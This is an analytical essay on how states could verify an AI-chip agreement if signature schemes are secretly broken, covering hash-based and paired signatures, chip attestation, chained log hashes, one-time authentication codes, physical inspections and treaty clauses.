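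The extra time may be short. The two companies found weaknesses separately within months, and they acknowledge that "American labs are not the only research labs". Wang expects a Chinese model to find the same result in a few months to a year. The announcement also helps rivals, as Google's partial disclosure of its quantum circuits did. Within a day, outsiders had narrowed the search to a few curves and probably to attacks that run on ordinary computers.

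The main argument against secrecy is that it leaves states with unequal knowledge. If the US were negotiating an AI agreement today, its officials could find out whether a proposed signature scheme was sound, while the other side would have to guess from the advice of the NSA, the agency that designed Dual_EC. The US could also decrypt recorded foreign messages, if the attack is practical. There is no public evidence that it is doing so, but a rival cannot check. Even if the US never exploits the weaknesses, other states now have more reason to suspect that it can forge signatures.

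Vague warnings also cause practical problems. Soghoian fears a rushed upgrade like the one before the year 2000, but without the years of planning and testing. In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Schneier (2026) says the NSA's urgency surprised him because the post-quantum algorithms are all relatively new. Two days before the NSA's notice, CIRG had asked AI companies to share which systems they had attacked, which of those attacks had failed, and how much effort they had spent. That information would help a relying state decide how far to trust P-384, and some of it might be publishable without revealing an attack.

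It is also unclear who should make the choice. The US has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose software flaws, but Soghoian thinks it favours secrecy and probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics. He argues that people outside the intelligence agencies should take part. In this case the companies took part, and their knowledge limited how long the government could stay silent. A government would not face that pressure if it alone had a quantum computer and kept it secret.

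A compromise would be to name the affected algorithms and give a rough cost for the attack, while keeping the method secret for longer. Confirming the target would help rival researchers somewhat, but they can already make a good guess. Meanwhile, owners of P-256 keys cannot tell whether a break costs ten thousand dollars or a billion. The compromise therefore looks better than the present arrangement, unless outsiders have not guessed the target.

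## Verification that would survive a secret break

A state that relies on digital signatures for verification may never learn that a rival can compute its private keys. Revoking certificates or ordering an emergency upgrade would not protect it, because both happen only after someone notices the break. It needs safeguards that work while everyone still believes the signatures are secure.

### Signatures that need only a hash function

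RSA depends on the difficulty of factoring, ECDSA on discrete logarithms, and ML-DSA on lattice problems. According to the textbook chapter *Hash-Based Signatures*, nobody has proved that any of these problems is hard, and one mathematical breakthrough could defeat a scheme built on them. All three schemes hash the message before signing it, so they also need a sound hash function. A hash-based signature needs only a sound hash function, so it makes the fewest assumptions.

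The simplest version, which Leslie Lamport published in 1979, signs one bit at a time. The signer picks two random secrets for each bit and publishes their hashes as the public key. The signer then reveals the first secret to sign a 0 or the second to sign a 1. Anyone can hash the revealed secret and compare the result with the public key. Signing a 256-bit message hash takes 512 secrets, of which the signer reveals 256. A forger who wanted to sign a message with a different hash would need at least one unrevealed secret, and so would have to find an input that produces its published hash. With a 256-bit hash function, that would take a quantum computer about 2¹²⁸ steps.

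A Lamport key is safe for only one signature, because a second would reveal more of the secret key. Two later schemes, LMS and XMSS, put many one-time keys under one public key, but the signer must track which ones it has used. Both schemes suit root and firmware keys, which are rarely used to sign. SLH-DSA, which NIST standardised in 2024, draws from so many keys that the signer doesn't have to track them.

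The main drawback is size. The post-quantum figures in this table come from *Integration of Post-Quantum Cryptography in the Keylime Agent for Quantum-Safe Remote Attestation* (Vaccaro, Bravi and Lioy, 2026).

| Scheme | Depends on | Public key | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA on P-384 | Discrete logarithms | 97 bytes | 96 bytes |
| ML-DSA-87 | Lattice problems | 2,592 bytes | 4,627 bytes |
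| SLH-DSA-256s | A hash function | 64 bytes | 29,792 bytes |

If 100,000 chips each sent one report a day, SLH-DSA signatures would add about 3 gigabytes a day, a twelfth of what the test-ban stations already send to Vienna. Bandwidth is therefore not a major obstacle, but SLH-DSA signs slowly. A sensible system might use hash-based keys at the top of the certificate chain and ML-DSA in the chips.

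### Why a second signature can fail

Many engineers would respond to the quantum threat by adding a post-quantum signature to the existing one, which helps only if the verifier stops accepting reports that carry the old signature alone. Otherwise, B could compute the old key, sign a false report with it and leave out the new signature. A forger has to break both schemes if the verifier requires both signatures, but only the weaker scheme if it accepts either.

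Current standards make it awkward to require both. NVIDIA's devices attest using a protocol called SPDM, which added ML-DSA and SLH-DSA in version 1.4. *SPDM 1.4 Features* (2025), a presentation by DMTF, which maintains the protocol, says that a device can hold separate sets of certificates for different algorithms, but the two sides can agree on only one signature algorithm at a time. A verifier that wanted both would probably have to request two reports from the chip and check that they matched.

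A verifier also needs to know that the new key belongs to the same chip. Suppose A and B set a cutoff of 1 January 2029. Before then, each chip creates a post-quantum key, uses its old key to sign a statement that the new key is its own, and sends the statement to A. From that date, A rejects any report not signed with the new key. A judges every record by the date it arrived, not the date written in it.

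Developers have proposed this kind of binding for blockchain accounts, and applying it to AI chips is an inference. Binding over a network protects only against a break that happens after the binding. If B could already compute the old keys in 2027, it could bind each chip's identity to a post-quantum key held on an ordinary server. A would then trust that server's reports, and the cutoff would make matters worse by giving them a signature that looked secure. Protecting against an earlier break would require A's inspectors to collect the new public keys directly from the chips, or the manufacturer to record them before the chips left the factory.

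### Which chips can change their signatures

The H100 is a poor candidate for an upgrade. NVIDIA could perhaps add ML-DSA to its firmware, but the chip's fixed elliptic-curve identity key would still have to sign the new key, and a CRQC could forge that signature. The way the chip derives its attestation key, partly from a fused secret, may be a worse problem. If that secret is the private identity key, anyone who computed the identity key could repeat the derivation for every later key, including a post-quantum one. NVIDIA has not published enough detail to determine whether it is.

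If the chip checks NVIDIA's signature on the firmware update with a breakable algorithm, a rival could forge the signature and install its own firmware instead.

NVIDIA's newer network hardware is only partly prepared for quantum code-breaking. In a manual for the ConnectX-9, a card that links AI servers, NVIDIA says the card checks its firmware with a combination of post-quantum and traditional cryptography. But the datasheet from NVIDIA (2025) lists the card's attestation protocol as SPDM 1.1 and 1.2, which predate the post-quantum algorithms. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists the ConnectX-9 and the NVLink6 switch among the devices that attest with version 1.1, and the edition from NVIDIA (2025) gives P-384 as the only signature type. The card could therefore reject forged firmware while a verifier accepted a forged attestation report about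 the card. In another manual, NVIDIA lists a "PQC Ready" version of the card as a prototype with its own part number, which suggests that owners of the ordinary card will not get full post-quantum protection through an update.

Trusted Computing Group's *Is your TPM truly PQC ready?* (2026) defines two labels for the TPMs in host computers. A "PQC-ready" TPM already meets the group's new specification, which covers ML-DSA and ML-KEM. A "PQC-upgradable" TPM does not, but its owner can securely upgrade it to do so. The upgrade process must itself resist quantum attack, which excludes TPMs that check updates only with RSA or elliptic curves. In August 2026 the group was still preparing to certify PQC-ready TPMs, and it warned that a ready TPM does not make the rest of the computer ready.

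The attestation procedure works with the new signatures. Vaccaro and colleagues added ML-DSA-87 to Keylime, a widely used attestation program, and designed a version in which a firmware TPM does the signing. Future data-centre chips may have similar support built in. Caliptra, an open design for the part of a chip that holds its identity, now includes ML-DSA and ML-KEM, according to the CHIPS Alliance, the industry group that publishes it. The group's documentation shows that Caliptra's fuses hold a hash covering both the manufacturer's elliptic-curve key and a second key, either LMS or ML-DSA.

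Steve Orrin, Intel's federal chief technologist, told the interviewer Yuval Boger that Intel had been building LMS and XMSS checks for firmware into its processors for five generations. He said a feature designed today would reach the market in about five years. An agreement signed in 2027 would therefore have to cover many chips that cannot sign securely. The parties could keep those chips at sites open to inspection and treat the chips' reports as weak evidence.

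### Exchanging hashes of logs

If B gives A a hash of its log every night, B can also chain the hashes so that the latest one protects every earlier log. Suppose Monday's log records that 2,000 chips trained a permitted model. On Tuesday, B hashes Monday's hash together with Tuesday's log, and it does the same each day after. If B later changes Monday's entry to 1,500 chips, Monday's hash and every hash after it will change, and none will match the ones A already holds.

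TPMs protect their own logs in the same way. Each new entry changes a running hash inside the TPM, and the verifier recomputes the hash from the log to check whether anyone has altered an entry. State B could also publish each day's hash in a newspaper, so neither side could later dispute it. The method would then survive a secret break, because a CRQC cannot practically find a second log with the same SHA-384 hash.

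A should also give B hashes of its inspection notes and meter readings as it makes them, so that it cannot later invent old evidence against B. Neither side has to reveal much. B can combine the logs of 10,000 chips in a tree of hashes and publish only the top hash. To disclose one chip's log later, B would supply the log and 14 hashes, which A could use to check that the log was in the tree. Each log should include some random data, so that A cannot identify its contents by hashing likely guesses.

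Hashes cannot expose a log that was false from the start, but they make B commit to each day's log before it knows which day A will ask about or what A has measured. A should therefore keep its meter readings secret until B's hash arrives. If A sends them home earlier over a link that B can decrypt, B can write its log to match.

### One-time authentication codes

A shared secret can protect a message against any computer. Mark Wegman and Larry Carter published the standard method in 1981. The sender and the receiver share two random numbers, *r* and *s*, and agree on a prime *p*. The sender splits the message into blocks, treats them as the coefficients of a polynomial, evaluates the polynomial at *r* and adds *s*. The remainder after division by *p* is the tag.

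For *p* = 101, *r* = 7, *s* = 20 and a message with the blocks 3 and 8, the sum is 3 × 7² + 8 × 7 + 20 = 223. The tag is the remainder after dividing by 101, which is 21. A forger who sees the message and the tag learns nothing about *r*, because for each of the 101 possible values of *r*, exactly one value of *s* gives 21. To change the 8 to a 9, the forger has to raise the tag by *r*, and any guess has a 1 in 101 chance of being right. Changing the 3 to a 4 means raising it by *r*². Two values of *r* can have the same square, so the best guess has a 2 in 101 chance. In general, the chance is at most the number of blocks divided by *p*. A quantum computer would not improve it, because no computation on the message and tag can reveal *r*.

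A realistic tag might use the prime 2⁶¹ − 1 and be 61 bits long. A 4,000-byte report splits into 534 blocks of 60 bits, so each forgery attempt has at most about a 1 in 4 quadrillion chance of succeeding. The two sides can keep the same *r* if they use a new *s* for every report, which uses up about 8 bytes of secret data per report. For 100,000 chips reporting daily for five years, the secrets would take up about 1.5 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick.

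The memory stick has to be carried by hand, because the holder of a CRQC could read the secrets if A sent them over a link protected by elliptic curves. The secrets would also have to be stored in chips that B owns, in a form that B could not extract. A could use the same secrets to forge B's reports. This problem led the designers of test-ban monitoring to use public-key signatures.

These codes are better suited to A's own equipment. If A's inspectors install a sealed power meter at B's site, only A needs to trust its readings, and the inspectors could load new secrets at each visit.

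### Inspections, meters and repeated calculations

Physical evidence does not depend on any algorithm. Harack and colleagues think a state can discover the broad shape of a rival's investment in computing and power on its own, for example from satellites, but needs the rival's cooperation to learn the details of what its computers do. The checks below are proposals by others, chiefly Baker and colleagues, but the sample sizes and costs are illustrative arithmetic, not results from trials.

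Counting chips is the simplest check. Suppose B has declared 10,000 chips at a site and secretly moved 100 of them elsewhere. Inspectors who picked 300 positions at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one chip missing. At five minutes a chip, the count would take 25 hours. The inspectors should choose the positions on the spot and compare serial numbers and seals, because a signed reply from the chip could be a forgery. A count cannot reveal a site that B never declared, so A would need sales records from the chip makers, satellite images or informants to find one.

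A good commercial power meter is accurate to about 0.5%. For 10,000 H100s drawing 7 megawatts, that margin equals the draw of 50 chips at full power. Ordinary changes in cooling and workload would mask more than that, so the smallest number of hidden chips a meter could detect is probably in the hundreds.

Inspectors can learn more about what the chips are doing by measuring the network. Chips that train a large model together exchange data constantly, and inspectors can trace the cables and measure the traffic without reading it. It would be hard to split a training run of the usual kind between two halls joined only by a slow link. This evidence may weaken with time. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will learn to spread training over distant sites with little loss of efficiency.

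Inspectors can also repeat part of a declared training run. Suppose B divides the run into 100,000 segments and hands over a hash of the model at the start and end of each one. A then picks 150 segments at random, and both sides watch while trusted chips repeat them. If B faked 2% of the segments, A would have about a 95% chance of picking at least one of them, while repeating only 0.15% of the run's computation. If B faked only 20 segments, the chance would be about 3%. Sampling can therefore catch large frauds with little computation, but it usually misses small ones and does not reveal runs that B has not declared. A must pick the segments after B has handed over the hashes, and should do so at the site because B might be reading the inspectors' messages.

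### Treaty clauses for broken cryptography

The terms of an agreement could reduce the damage from a secret break. The three clauses suggested here are inferences from how such a break would work, although the first closely resembles US policy.

Replacing algorithms on a fixed timetable limits how long a forger can exploit a secret break. If the parties replaced an algorithm only when they suspected a break, an undetected break could last as long as the agreement. If they changed algorithms every five years and a break came at a random moment, a forger would have two and a half years on average before the next change. The replacement has to come from a different mathematical family, since a quantum computer that breaks one elliptic curve can break another of similar size. A timetable also lets a suspicious state change its signature algorithm without accusing anyone.

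New purchases for US national security systems must include post-quantum cryptography from January 2027, as Orrin told Boger. Orrin also wants owners to be able to swap one post-quantum algorithm for another, in case the first fails. Otto drew the same lesson from the NSA's December 2026 warning, writing that agility, "not faith in any single algorithm", is the real measure of readiness. For AI chips, that means including two families of signature from the start.

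The treaty could let either party dispute any signed record without giving a reason. The record would then carry no weight until inspectors had visited the site, perhaps within three days, and compared the logs with the hashes exchanged earlier. Because no reason is required, a state that had learned the truth about a record by reading its rival's messages could ask for an inspection without exposing its source. An accused state could use the same procedure to clear its name. The treaty would have to limit the number of disputes each year, or a party could use them to look around its rival's data centres.

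**States should not make accusations based on signatures alone.** Suppose allies think there is a 50% chance that A can forge signatures, and so put the chance that B is guilty at 36% after A publishes an incriminating report. A power reading that is ten times as likely if B is guilty as if B is innocent would raise that figure to about 85%. The reading must be independent of the report, so one that A could also have forged would not count. The same rule should apply to clean reports, so that no state relaxes its export controls because of them alone.

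Under the third clause, B might go unpunished for a violation that a genuine signature had proved, because forbidden firmware on a chip may leave no physical trace. That risk seems acceptable for sanctions, which need the support of other states. It would be less acceptable if the clause also limited what A may do to protect itself, such as stopping its own chip sales.

### Intrusion, cost and new mathematics

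The most serious objection is that the safeguards best at catching lies also reveal the most about B, a trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. Inspectors who walk through a data centre can see how many chips B has and how it connects them. A state that uses the same buildings for military work may refuse them entry. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, and they consider putting a mutually verified data centre on neutral ground. Both measures would help more with new sites than with existing ones.

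Cost is probably a weaker objection, at least to counting chips. Visiting 100 sites four times a year, at 25 hours a visit, would take 10,000 hours a year, about what six people work. Travel, security clearances and equipment would add a great deal to the cost, but a state that spends billions on chips could afford it. Redesigning the chips would be more expensive, although makers that sell to the US government will have to do much of that work anyway.

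The newer mathematics has a mixed record. In 2022 researchers used an ordinary computer to break SIKE, a post-quantum key-exchange scheme that had reached the fourth round of NIST's selection process. In 2026 Anthropic's research cut the estimated work needed to break HAWK-256, a lattice signature that NIST was considering, from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, and its designers withdrew it. The lattice results of November 2026 were minor by comparison.

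The failures of SIKE and HAWK-256 are a reason to pair signature schemes rather than keep only the old ones. If someone broke ML-DSA on an ordinary computer, a verifier that also required P-384 would still be safe unless a rival had a CRQC or an unpublished attack on elliptic curves. But a rival with a CRQC could then forge both signatures, so a state that takes this danger seriously should pair ML-DSA with SLH-DSA instead and accept larger reports.
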